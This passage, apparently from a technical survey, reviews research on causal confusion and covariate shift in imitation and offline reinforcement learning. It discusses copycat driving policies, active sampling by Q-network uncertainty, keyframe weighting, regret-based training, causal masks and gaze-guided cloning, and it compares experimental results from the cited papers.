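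With enough data, the harm from a long history can mostly disappear. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies with different history lengths, architectures and amounts of data. Long histories never hurt performance in a lifting task, but they did in two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square part over a peg, when data were scarce. That harm shrank as the researchers added demonstrations. One widely used architecture did badly with long histories, which may explain some earlier failures. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also found that a longer history improved performance, while letting the robot react to new observations more often.

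### Is this a causal problem at all?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. They call the problem covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the learner meets a different mix of inputs in use than in training, while the right action for each input stays the same. The shift gets worse because the learner's actions affect its later inputs. If a car brakes once by mistake, its last action is now "brake", so it brakes again, and its behavior moves further from anything the expert did.

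Their main argument is that de Haan and colleagues are wrong to treat the previous state and action as a confounder, because the learner in de Haan's experiments can observe all the relevant variables. Observation and action are confounded only if p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X), and the two are equal when nothing is hidden. In the brake-light example, some recorded frames show the light on and the road clear, just before the driver releases the brake. The right prediction for those frames is to drive on, which is also what the driver would do if someone switched the light on by hand. Plain cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to represent that policy. On this view, a clone fails because it has too little data or an unsuitable network.

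Spencer and colleagues ran new tests of behavioral cloning, using 25 expert demonstrations per task. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found that adding the previous action to the policy's input hurt performance, it slightly improved the score, from −107.8 to −105.4. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot task, it lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied between runs by more than this drop. Spencer and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to weaker optimization and different networks. They didn't compare policies with and without the previous action on Hopper or the Atari games.

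The remedy they favour depends on how difficult the problem is. If the network can represent the expert's policy, more data and a larger network are enough. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, the learner needs an expert who will correct it there. Spencer and colleagues think many real tasks lie in between: the network is imperfect, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner will. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state. With an error rate of ε, the bound on cloning's mistakes over H steps then grows with HCε, or with H²ε if that is smaller. They can remove the dependence on C without asking the expert anything more, by running the learner in a simulator and giving each recorded example a weight of

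(how often the learner visits the state) / (how often the expert does).

Suppose the stuck car's training data has 1,000 recorded steps. The last action was "brake" in 500 of them, with the light green in 25 and red in 475. The copycat keeps braking, so it never leaves these two situations, and if the light is green half the time, it spends half its time in each. The green-light examples therefore get a weight of 0.5 / 0.025 = 20, and the red-light examples get about 1.05. Examples in which the car was already accelerating get zero for now. The copycat is wrong on 5% of the original data but half of the reweighted data, so retraining strongly favours watching the light.

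The two views lead to different expectations.

| | Causal confusion | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations of the same kind | help slowly, because the misleading correlation remains | close the gap if the network is flexible enough |
| The last action as an input | harmful unless the policy learns to ignore it | often useful for smooth control |
| Favoured remedy | interventions that identify the true causes | more data, reweighting with a simulator, or an expert who corrects the learner |

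Agarwal and colleagues' results favour the covariate-shift view on the first point, at least for robot arms, since the harm from history shrank with more demonstrations. Canevaro and colleagues' results favour it on the second, because the vehicle's state began to help once training included the policy's own driving. But a policy that acts and observes the results is also intervening, so the causal view can explain that improvement too.

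Spencer and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumption of full coverage, which real demonstrations seldom satisfy. With limited data, it matters which feature the network relies on, and covariate shift doesn't explain why masking the dashboard should help while masking the windshield would be disastrous. Causal confusion also doesn't require feedback, since the corner misleads the maze agent even though the agent's moves never change where the object is.

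Spencer and colleagues also concede that the causal account is right when the expert knows something the learner can't observe. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren, but the recordings have no sound. The last action is useful evidence in the recordings, because a driver who has just braked may well have heard a siren and should keep braking. But when the network brakes by mistake, its braking isn't evidence of a siren, and it keeps braking anyway. Here p(A | do(X)) and p(A | X) differ, and even unlimited recordings wouldn't correct the policy. This is a realistic worry for robots that learn from people, who use their memory and see things the robot's cameras miss. An expert who supplied the right action while the network drove would correct this, because the network would see many cases in which it had braked and there was no siren.

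## Sampling the rare episodes more often

Giving some recorded examples more weight can fix a copycat policy, as with the stuck car, but Spencer and colleagues need a simulator to calculate the weights. Gupta and colleagues looked for weights they could calculate from the recordings alone. Their method, active sampling, changes only how often training draws each transition. It can be used without knowing which episodes are unusual or what the spurious cue is.

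### From scores to batches

Training begins with one epoch of uniform sampling, because the uncertainty of a newly initialized network is a poor guide to the data. From the second epoch on, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Score every transition in the dataset, with high scores where the Q-networks are uncertain or wrong.
2. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores to get a probability.
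3. Draw batches with those probabilities and train CQL on them, using the same objective as before.
4. After four gradient steps in Traffic-World, or eight in the maze, compute all the scores again.

Suppose varied-goal transitions make up 3.2% of the data and score ten times as high as the others. Their share of each batch becomes

(0.032 × 10) / (0.032 × 10 + 0.968 × 1) ≈ 0.25.

A batch of 2,048 then contains about 509 of them instead of 66, and each one comes up every 8 to 12 batches instead of every 60 to 90. The factor of ten is only an illustration, since in practice the ratio changes during training as the networks learn the transitions and their high scores fall.

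The earlier two-cue example shows why sampling rare episodes more often could matter so much. With no weight on the true cue, the spurious cue's weight stops growing at 3.5 when 3% of cases are rare, and at log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, when 25% are rare. At the lower weight, the model is much less confident on the common cases, so it keeps learning about the true cue from them, and the gradient on the true cue's weight is more than six times as large.

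Active sampling resembles prioritized experience replay, an established method for online learning that draws transitions with larger TD errors more often. Prioritized replay often shrinks the updates from frequently drawn transitions to correct for the changed mix of data. Here, a full correction would cancel the effect of sampling some transitions more often, since a transition drawn ten times as often would count a tenth as much each time. Gupta and colleagues found that training worked better without any correction.

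### Three scores

One score is the size of the TD error. The other two measure how much the Q-networks disagree about an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average of the available ones:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ w(a′) Q(s, a′), where w(a′) = exp Q(s, a′) / Σ exp Q(s, a″).

The weights w are larger for actions with high estimated values. The Variance-data score is the variance, across networks, of the recorded action's advantage. The Variance-greedy score is the same variance for the action the agent currently rates highest.

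Raw Q-values would be misleading because each network learns from its own targets, so all its values can drift up or down together. Suppose one network values two moves at 5 and 3, and another values them at 9 and 7. The networks' values differ by 4 on each move, but both put the first move ahead by 2. Both give the first move an advantage of 0.24, so the variance of the advantage is zero.

If the second network's values were 5 and 7 instead, both networks would give the first move the same value but rank it differently against the second move. The first move's advantage would be 0.24 in one network and −1.76 in the other. This is the kind of disagreement to look for at a junction where one path leads to the object and the other to the corner.

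### Faster learning in the maze and Traffic-World

In the maze, active sampling mainly made training faster, matching uniform sampling's best reward in half the gradient steps. Sampling with the variance-based scores also took less wall-clock time to reach that reward, even with the extra computation for scoring. The speed matters most when training stops early, before uniformly trained agents have caught up on random goals.

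In Traffic-World, the three scores differed in how reliably sampling with them removed the delay that the spurious tile caused. Agents trained with the variance-based scores found a good policy quickly. With TD-error sampling, some runs succeeded very early, but results varied widely between random seeds.

Gupta and colleagues also checked the Variance-data scores of transitions where the tile was yellow but the expert moved forward anyway because there was room. After one epoch of uniform training, these exceptions fell in the 98th percentile. The algorithm had no information about which feature was spurious, so this is good evidence that disagreement between networks can reveal where a spurious cue fails. However, they report this check for only one kind of exception.

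### Enduro

Enduro is an Atari racing game that rewards the agent for overtaking cars. It was one of the few of the 20 Atari games where displaying the previous action caused causal confusion, consistently slowing learning and lowering the final reward. The experiment therefore tests active sampling where the problem is known to exist. A redundant cue often does little harm, as in the other games.

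Sampling by each of the three scores raised the highest reward by about 40% over uniform sampling. Gupta and colleagues then trained agents on randomly chosen fractions of the recordings.

| Share of the data kept | Uniform | Variance-data | Variance-greedy | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

With 70% of the data, every form of active sampling beat uniform sampling on the whole dataset. Uniform sampling also improved by 40% as the share of data rose from 50% to 90%, so more of the same data did help, but less than changing how the existing data were sampled, at least with the Variance-data score. Gupta and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they conclude that simply acquiring more data is unlikely to resolve causal confusion if the data stay skewed.

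Gupta and colleagues don't report how actively trained agents do when the previous action is absent from the screen, which would be a useful control. Prioritized replay usually helps online agents whether or not they are causally confused, so some of the 40% gain may be a general benefit of active sampling.

One experiment tested whether the quality of the uncertainty estimates matters. It trained a group of three Q-networks and a group of ten on identical transitions, chosen using the uncertainty of only one group. When the choice was based on the larger group's uncertainty, even the group of three learned faster, though it levelled off at a lower reward than the group of ten. When it was based on the smaller group's uncertainty, the group of ten learned more slowly. The difference shrank when both groups started with a longer period of uniform sampling, presumably because the smaller group's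 estimates had time to improve.

### When high scores mislead

A transition can have a large TD error because the network is wrong or because the outcome is random. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, showed the difference with five slot machines whose payouts all averaged 2 but varied by different amounts. Sampling by TD error kept selecting the noisiest machine, even when the estimate of its average was already good. In a small grid world, it drew too many transitions from squares with random rewards and too few from near the goal.

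Their remedy is to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce, E, from noise that it can't, A, and to give each transition the priority

½ log(1 + E/A).

If two transitions both have E = 1, but one has A = 0.1 and the other A = 4, their priorities are 1.20 and 0.11. The less noisy transition is worth drawing about ten times as often because the network learns more from each sample of it. Across 57 Atari games, this priority produced a higher median score than TD error did, even when both used the same group of networks. These agents learned online, so the result may not hold for fixed datasets. Gupta and colleagues leave environments with noisy rewards and transitions to future work.

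For causal confusion, an error that all the networks share may be a bigger problem than noise. If all five Q-networks have learned to predict a reward in the corner, they may give similar values for going there even when the object is elsewhere, and the variance-based scores will then be low. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every network starts out identical, so their estimates never differ, however wrong they are. Their measure of E therefore also includes the squared distance between the average estimate and its target.

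Even that may not be enough offline, because the target can contain the same error, as in the earlier example of the empty corner. The last move of an episode is an exception, since its target is the reward of 10. In a varied-goal maze, a corner-seeking network would predict less than 10 for that move, so the TD error would be large. But the skewed dataset contains only 200 such moves, between 0.1% and 0.2% of all transitions.

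The Traffic-World exceptions scored highly after one epoch, when the networks still disagreed about them. It is not known whether the networks would still disagree after learning the spurious cue thoroughly.

### Instability and cost

Sampling the same transition repeatedly can make the Q-values of neighbouring states and actions grow without limit. Gupta and colleagues saw this in the maze and Traffic-World with the TD-error and Variance-data scores, but not with Variance-greedy. Limiting the size of each gradient step helped somewhat.

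They also tried giving each episode a single score, such as the highest score among its transitions. This made training in Traffic-World much more stable, probably because an informative transition changes the targets of the transitions before it, so it helps to train on them together. But someone has to choose the rule for combining the scores.

Scoring also takes a lot of computation. In the maze, the algorithm trains on 16,384 transitions over eight gradient steps, then has to rescore all 124,000 to 186,000. It scores roughly 8 to 11 times as many transitions as it trains on, although scoring a transition takes less computation than training on it. TD-error scores take twice as long to compute as variance scores.

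A version that uses less computation updates the scores only for transitions in the current batch. In Enduro, this slightly lowered the final reward and doubled the number of gradient steps needed to reach it, because many scores were out of date.

### Repeating examples does not add variety

Resampling can't add counterexamples that the dataset doesn't contain. Even if the dataset has 200 varied-goal episodes, drawing them eight times as often only gives the agent more practice on the same 200 mazes, and may lead it to memorize them.

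Robot experiments show that repeating rare examples can achieve little. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy on ten simulated tasks, with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and only 5 of the rarest. The rarest task made up 3.2% of the demonstrations, coincidentally the same share as the varied-goal episodes in the maze dataset. They drew each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations and a smaller q gives rare tasks a larger share of the draws. At q = 0.25, the rarest task's share rises to about 8%.

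| Sampling | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| original mix | 26.5% |
| q = 0.75 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.50 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.25 | 27.1% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety. In rare tasks, the policy trained on the skewed data was about four times as likely to fail while approaching the object as a policy trained on a larger, balanced dataset, but only 1.6 times as likely to fail after reaching it. The skewed-data policy had seen the object in too few positions to learn where to reach. They therefore made new examples by taking the approach movements from common tasks and replacing the object with one from a rare task.

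This test is harder than the maze in one respect, because a rare robot task requires a movement the policy may not have learned, whereas the maze agent already knows how to navigate and has to learn where to go. But the two problems can occur together. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when visual evidence for a rare task is insufficient, robot policies increasingly fall back on the actions of common tasks. The maze agent does much the same when it goes to the corner because the object is hard to find.

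### Weighting the moments when the expert changes action

Someone who already knows the spurious cue can find the exceptions more directly, by training a model on that cue alone and checking where its predictions fail. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied this method to the copycat problem in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They first trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions, without images. This network makes its largest errors when the expert does something new, such as accelerating as a light turns green. Its squared error on each recorded step then determines how much that step counts when the real policy trains.

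Wen and colleagues argue that cloning will favour copying whenever the copycat's error on the recordings is lower than that of the policy that would earn the most reward. In the earlier traffic example, the copycat was wrong on 5% of steps, while a policy that misread the light one time in ten was wrong on 10%. If each step where the driver changes action counts five times, the copycat's weighted error becomes

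(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) ≈ 21%.

The policy that watches the light still has an error of about 10% if its mistakes are spread evenly, so training now favours it. A weight of just over two would be enough to produce this result.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on the heaviest-traffic version of a standard benchmark. The table shows the percentage of test drives that each policy completed. In DAgger, an expert labels situations that the policy reaches while driving; here the expert labeled 120,000.

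| Policy | Car's speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| image history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| image history, keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| image history, DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| image history, boosting | 3.0 | 10.0 |

When the policy received the car's speed as an input, keyframe weighting only offset the harm from adding a history of earlier images. The current image and the speed contained nearly everything needed for driving, so earlier images added little. Without the speed, the policy needed the history, and keyframe weighting raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. Keyframe weighting also outperformed ordinary behavior cloning with a history in three simulated robot tasks.

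Boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the policy gets wrong, did far worse than no weighting at all. Active sampling by TD error is similar, so it may have the same problem. Weighting by the copycat network's errors worked much better because those errors identify examples where one particular cue fails, while a policy's own errors can have many causes.

When speed was included as an input, the keyframe-weighted policy drove better than the unweighted one, even though its average error on held-out recordings was slightly higher. It was more accurate when the expert changed action and slightly less accurate the rest of the time.

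If the weights are too even, the policy still copies, but if they are too steep, it neglects ordinary driving. One policy with very steep weights sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Errors in the recorded actions would also receive large weights, because the copycat network can't predict them either.

Computing the weights took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset, and is only needed once. An equivalent for the maze would be to train a network on images with the object erased, then give more weight to the expert moves that the network predicted badly. Gupta and colleagues' scores are less targeted, but they don't require knowing which feature to erase.

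### Choosing robot demonstrations

Robotics researchers have developed many ways of choosing or reweighting training data. *FACTR 2* (2026) lists eight for imitation learning and several reinforcement learning methods that emphasize actions with high returns. Favouring high returns would do little to correct the skew in the maze dataset, because the expert earns the full reward in both kinds of episode.

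*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) selects demonstrations by their effect on the robot's behavior. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. The robot first attempts the task repeatedly, scoring +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A demonstration gets a high rating if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and a low rating if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The researchers then remove the lowest-rated demonstrations and retrain the model.

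One of their tests is much like the maze problem. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls usually had a white background. When tested against a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally even with another book on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials. The success rate rose to 84% after the method removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background from the demonstrations.

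With 25 trials per policy, those figures correspond to 11 and 21 successes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A method that selects diverse, predictable demonstrations barely helped, because it ranked the more uniform horizontal pulls higher. Agia and colleagues needed only 25 real-robot attempts to rate the demonstrations, but those attempts had to include cases where the cue fails, because the harmful demonstrations would have looked useful if every test shelf had matched the usual colours.

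Results on ordinary robot data are less encouraging. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods, including its own implementation of CUPID, on demonstrations from people of varying skill. No selection did significantly better than training on the full dataset. In a task of fitting a square part over a peg, training on the 75% of demonstrations that CUPID chose led to 82.0% success, compared with 79.7% for the full dataset and 76.3% for a random 75%. The 95% interval for CUPID's advantage over the full dataset ran from −1.5 to +6.1 percentage points, so a useful gain is still possible.

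Xu and colleagues also show that such a gain can disappear when the test procedure changes. Under their original procedure, training on only the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then changed which version of each policy they reported, the number of test runs and the random seed for testing. With these changes, the same training runs gave success rates of 79.5% for the selected demonstrations and 80.5% for the full set.

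These results are consistent with the bookshelf test. The demonstrators' skill varied, but the data had no deliberately added misleading cue, so discarding demonstrations mostly removed useful examples. Agia and colleagues had also found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance in the square-part task. Selection seems most promising when a particular group of examples teaches the wrong rule.

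According to Xu and colleagues, *Quality over Quantity* (2026) judges demonstrations without testing the robot, by estimating each one's influence on validation loss. This should help filter out failed demonstrations, but if the validation data have the same skew as the training data, demonstrations that teach the spurious cue will usually seem helpful.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives a recorded action more weight when the model can identify the action's actual result among a set of alternatives, and caps that weight. This guards against noisy data, but it might also give less weight to rare cases that the model has not yet learned.

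### Training where the agent has most to gain

With a simulator, training can choose whole levels instead of recordings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose them by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is a better guide than a low return. In a maze where the cheese is walled off, every agent earns nothing, so the return is low but the regret is zero. A method that simply looked for low returns could spend its time on impossible mazes, much as TD-error sampling can get stuck on noise.

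Their second theorem concerns policies that minimize the largest regret an adversary could cause by choosing the levels. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return in use is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of those levels it meets. The proof is short. The agent sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Average regret can't exceed worst-case regret, so

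regret in use ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε.

Unlike the guarantee for ordinary training, this one doesn't depend on how common the distinguishing levels are. The corner-seeking agent in the earlier example passed as near-optimal because it failed in only 3.2% of mazes. But if its regret in one of those mazes is 0.5, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would fail the theorem's condition.

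No practical method finds the worst levels perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations that both store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. Prioritized level replay alternates between checking newly generated levels for high regret and training on the stored ones. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

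Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mix. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalize correctly, while all the regret-based versions did so with 1%. When ACCEL could compute the best possible return exactly, it performed well in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

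The best possible return is usually unknown, so the methods have to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved in each level. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by luck, and its regret looked smaller than it was. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

In offline learning, an expert's recording shows roughly the best return possible in a maze, but nothing in the dataset shows what return the learner itself would get there. The learner's Q-function can estimate that return, but its values may be wrong. Measuring the return requires a simulator or a sufficiently accurate learned model of the environment, and the reward must also be correct in the unusual levels.

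A simulator can also create episodes that are missing from the original data, which reordering recordings cannot do. In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues started from a mix with no distinguishing levels but let ACCEL's edits create them, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner. Training could still prevent goal misgeneralization.

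## Finding the true cue with information the dataset lacks

Changing how often training uses each recording can't help when every recording fits the wrong rule. This happens if the spurious cue and the true cue always appear together in the data. It also happens if the expert acted on a true cue that the learner cannot observe.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first problem with a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. Suppose the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the bowl. "Go to the cup", "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" and "go halfway between those two points" all match every demonstration. If someone then puts the cup at the 50 cm mark and the bowl at the 10 cm mark, these rules send the gripper to 50, 20 and 35 cm respectively.

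For a linear policy, the problem takes one line of algebra. Let Z be the matrix of recorded inputs and W* the weights the human actually uses. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, there is some nonzero V for which ZV = 0, and so

Z(W* + V) = ZW*.

The wrong weights W* + V fit the demonstrations exactly as well as the right weights W*, because ZV = 0. Drawing some rows of Z more often doesn't change this, so no resampling scheme can favour W*. Identifying W* takes more information, which can come from letting the policy act, asking the expert, or assuming something about which features matter.

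### Training a policy for every possible set of causes

De Haan and colleagues get the missing information by letting the policy act or by asking the expert. Each of n features may or may not influence the expert's action, so they train a single network to cover all 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. For each training example, they draw a random mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, and set the features marked zero to zero. The network receives both the masked features and the mask, so it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. It learns to predict the expert's action as usual.

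After training, setting the mask gives a policy that relies only on the chosen features. With the cup and the bowl there are four such policies, and three of them fit the recordings perfectly. The robot tries all four in scenes where the cup and bowl are apart to find out which is right. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time when it uses only the cup, 50% when it uses both, and 10% when it uses only the bowl or neither. Including the cup raises the average success rate by 60 percentage points, and including the bowl lowers it by 20, so the best policy uses the cup and ignores the bowl.

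Trying every mask soon becomes impossible, since 30 features already allow more than a billion. De Haan and colleagues therefore give each feature a weight wᵢ and draw masks with probability

p(G) ∝ exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ).

After every episode, the search uses linear regression to refit the weights to the rewards so far, which makes promising masks more likely in the next episode. Linear regression leaves 30 numbers to estimate instead of a billion. The search needs only the total reward of each episode.

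The other version of the algorithm queries an expert. It runs policies with different masks, picks the states where they disagree most, and gets the right action for those states from the expert. The search then favours masks whose policies agree with the expert.

In MountainCar and Hopper, where the misleading feature was the expert's previous action, the mask search needed tens of episodes to bring the reward close to that of policies that had never seen this feature. The chosen masks kept the true causes and left out the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. However, the extra feature made no significant difference to GAIL, which reached a higher reward than the expert-query version of the mask search. DAgger needed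 hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

Images don't come divided into features, so for three Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each screen into a short list of numbers (30 for Pong and Enduro, 50 for UpNDown) and reconstructs the screen from them. The compression reduced the reward somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the mask search did as well as a policy that had the same compression but no misleading symbol on the screen. In Enduro, it closed part of the gap. Asking the expert did not work in these games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

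The method also depends on features that separate the cues. If one number mixes the ball's position with the misleading symbol, no mask can keep the position and drop the symbol. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three-number state at random, so each new number mixed all three old ones.

| Search | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of acting | −137 | −145 |
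| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Rewards closer to zero are better, so mixing hurt both searches, especially the one that relied on the expert.

The trials also have to include situations where the cue fails. When the cue is the previous action, this happens automatically, because the policy's own mistakes break the link between the last action and the right next one. When the cue is a misleading bowl or corner, these situations have to be set up deliberately. If a robot practised only in kitchens where the cup stands beside the bowl, every mask that includes either object would get the same score.

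### Searching without separate features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that the features needn't be separate. They proved that a learner can identify how the action depends on its direct causes even when parts of the observation are causally linked. They added de Haan and colleagues' masks to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a robot policy that predicts a sequence of actions at once, to make Causal-ACT.

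In their test, a simulated robot picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay in the same places in every demonstration, and the experimenters removed them for the main test. The table shows how often the robot completed the transfer without them.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ACT | 0.23 |
| ACT, 1 to 6 irrelevant cubes, every number equally common | 0.91 |
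| Causal-ACT, mask chosen by search | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, no features hidden | 0.02 |

ACT had succeeded 89% of the time with the six cubes present, so removing objects irrelevant to the task was enough to ruin its performance. Searching for a mask clearly helped, but a random mask already doubled ACT's success rate, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from training with half the features hidden, regardless of which half. The policy with no features hidden failed almost completely, probably because a random mask almost never keeps all the features, so the network had hardly been trained on that input.

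The theorem shows only that the right function is identifiable once the direct causes are known, and the search still has to find those causes. Causal-ACT turns its images into 153,600 numbers, so there are 2¹⁵³⁶⁰⁰ possible masks, and even the linear shortcut has 153,600 weights to estimate from a modest number of trials. Chen and colleagues list the size of this space as a limitation. The search is more likely to find a mask that works than the true set of causes. It also needs trials with a reward, and all the tests were in simulation.

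Varying the number, position and colour of the irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations did slightly better than the search. This required new demonstrations, and it worked much worse when most of them still had many cubes. When every demonstration had six cubes in varying places and colours, the success rate was only 0.34.

### Removing a cue that the designer already knows

In the copycat problem, the spurious cue is known to be the expert's previous action, so Wen and colleagues (2020) needed no search or trial runs. They split the policy into an encoder, which turns recent observations into a short summary, and a decoder, which predicts the next action from that summary. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the same summary. The encoder is trained to make the decoder's predictions accurate and the adversary's inaccurate.

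If a driver repeats the last action on 95% of steps, a summary that reveals nothing about the last action can reveal very little about the next one, so the encoder should not remove every trace of the last action. Wen and colleagues solved this by also giving the adversary the correct next action. The adversary can then infer whatever the next action reveals about the previous one, so removing that information from the summary doesn't make the adversary less accurate. Training therefore only pushes the encoder to remove the rest, which is the part that supports copying. A further penalty limits the total information in the summary.

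They compared this method with plain cloning and with de Haan and colleagues' search, which they allowed 100 interactions with the environment. The table gives average reward for the six simulated robots with hidden velocities.

| Robot | Plain clone | Mask search | Adversarial removal | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | could not run | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 145 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
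| Humanoid | 565 | could not run | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 474 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 714 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Adversarial removal beat the plain clone on every robot, though on Humanoid the gain was tiny compared with the gap between the clone and the expert. Wen and colleagues believe the mask search did badly because it could not learn separate features here. The search could not run on the two robots with the largest observations.

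Prediction error was again a poor guide to reward. On Hopper, the policy trained with the adversary but no general limit on information had about ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet its reward of 683 was more than twice the clone's.

The method works only for a cue that someone can name and record. Wen and colleagues also report that the improvement was not yet significant when the policies took images as input.

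### Hiding objects at random

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that makes a weaker assumption. The designer assumes that the spurious cue coincides with an object in the image, but doesn't need to know which one. A network first assigns each part of an image one of a limited set of codes, which tend to correspond to objects. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them. If a policy relied on one object, that object would often be hidden, so training favours policies that use several.

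Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, compared OREO with other methods on 15 Atari games. On average, OREO scored 13.0% higher than plain cloning on the normal games and 11.3% higher when the screen displayed the previous action. It scored lower than plain cloning in some games, such as Alien with the action displayed, where OREO scored 831 and plain cloning 1,002. Banayeeanzade and colleagues left OREO out of their driving tests because it trained too slowly.

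Random hiding treats the true cue and the spurious one alike, which in the maze could strengthen the policy's reliance on the spurious cue. The policy can locate the corner from the walls, so hiding an object would not hide the corner. If OREO hid the goal object in a fixed-goal episode, the expert would still go to the corner, and the policy would get more practice going there without seeing the goal.

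### Recording where people look

People tend to look at what matters for their next action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded players' eye movements while they played Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in the CARLA simulator for 71 minutes. Their method, GABRIL, turns each gaze point into a soft bright spot on a dark image. It adds fainter spots for the moments just before and after, since a player may remember one object and be about to look at another. Training then minimizes

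cloning error + λ · (difference between the network's activity map and the gaze map)²,

where the activity map shows how strongly the network responds to each part of the image. The policy doesn't need gaze data once training is over.

This method assumes that an expert's gaze does not depend on the spurious cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if this is true, and if the policy uses only information in the gaze map, changes in the spurious cue cannot affect the policy's actions. They acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly. Distracting objects sometimes draw an expert's gaze, and a policy needs to know more than where to look.

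With the previous action displayed on the screen, GABRIL scored 27.1% above plain cloning on average, more than twice OREO's gain. On the normal games, the two methods tied. GABRIL only partly offset the harm from displaying the action. In 11 of the 15 games, it still scored lower than plain cloning did on the normal version. In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones.

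Collecting gaze data takes an eye tracker and a person facing a screen, which is awkward when the expert has to move around, as in a kitchen. In the two games where Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the amount of gaze data, gaze for 20% of the data was enough for reasonable performance. The method doesn't address policies that copy their previous action. A gaze map shows which part of the image matters, but a policy can attend to the right part in several successive frames and still use them to infer its last action.

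### Asking the teacher to mark the relevant objects

A teacher can also tell the robot what matters. In Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and talks while demonstrating, for example saying "pick up the cup". The markers give the robot the objects' positions, and training requires part of its internal representation to encode those positions. Software finds the objects that the teacher mentioned or marked and blacks out the rest of each image. The policy learns from these masked images. A second encoder then learns to produce the same representation from ordinary images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

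This supplies the information that the cup-and-bowl recordings lack. In one test on a real robot arm, a bowl always stood in front of the cup during training but not during testing. On this task and three others, with 10 or 20 demonstrations each, CIVIL outperformed methods that used language or object detection.

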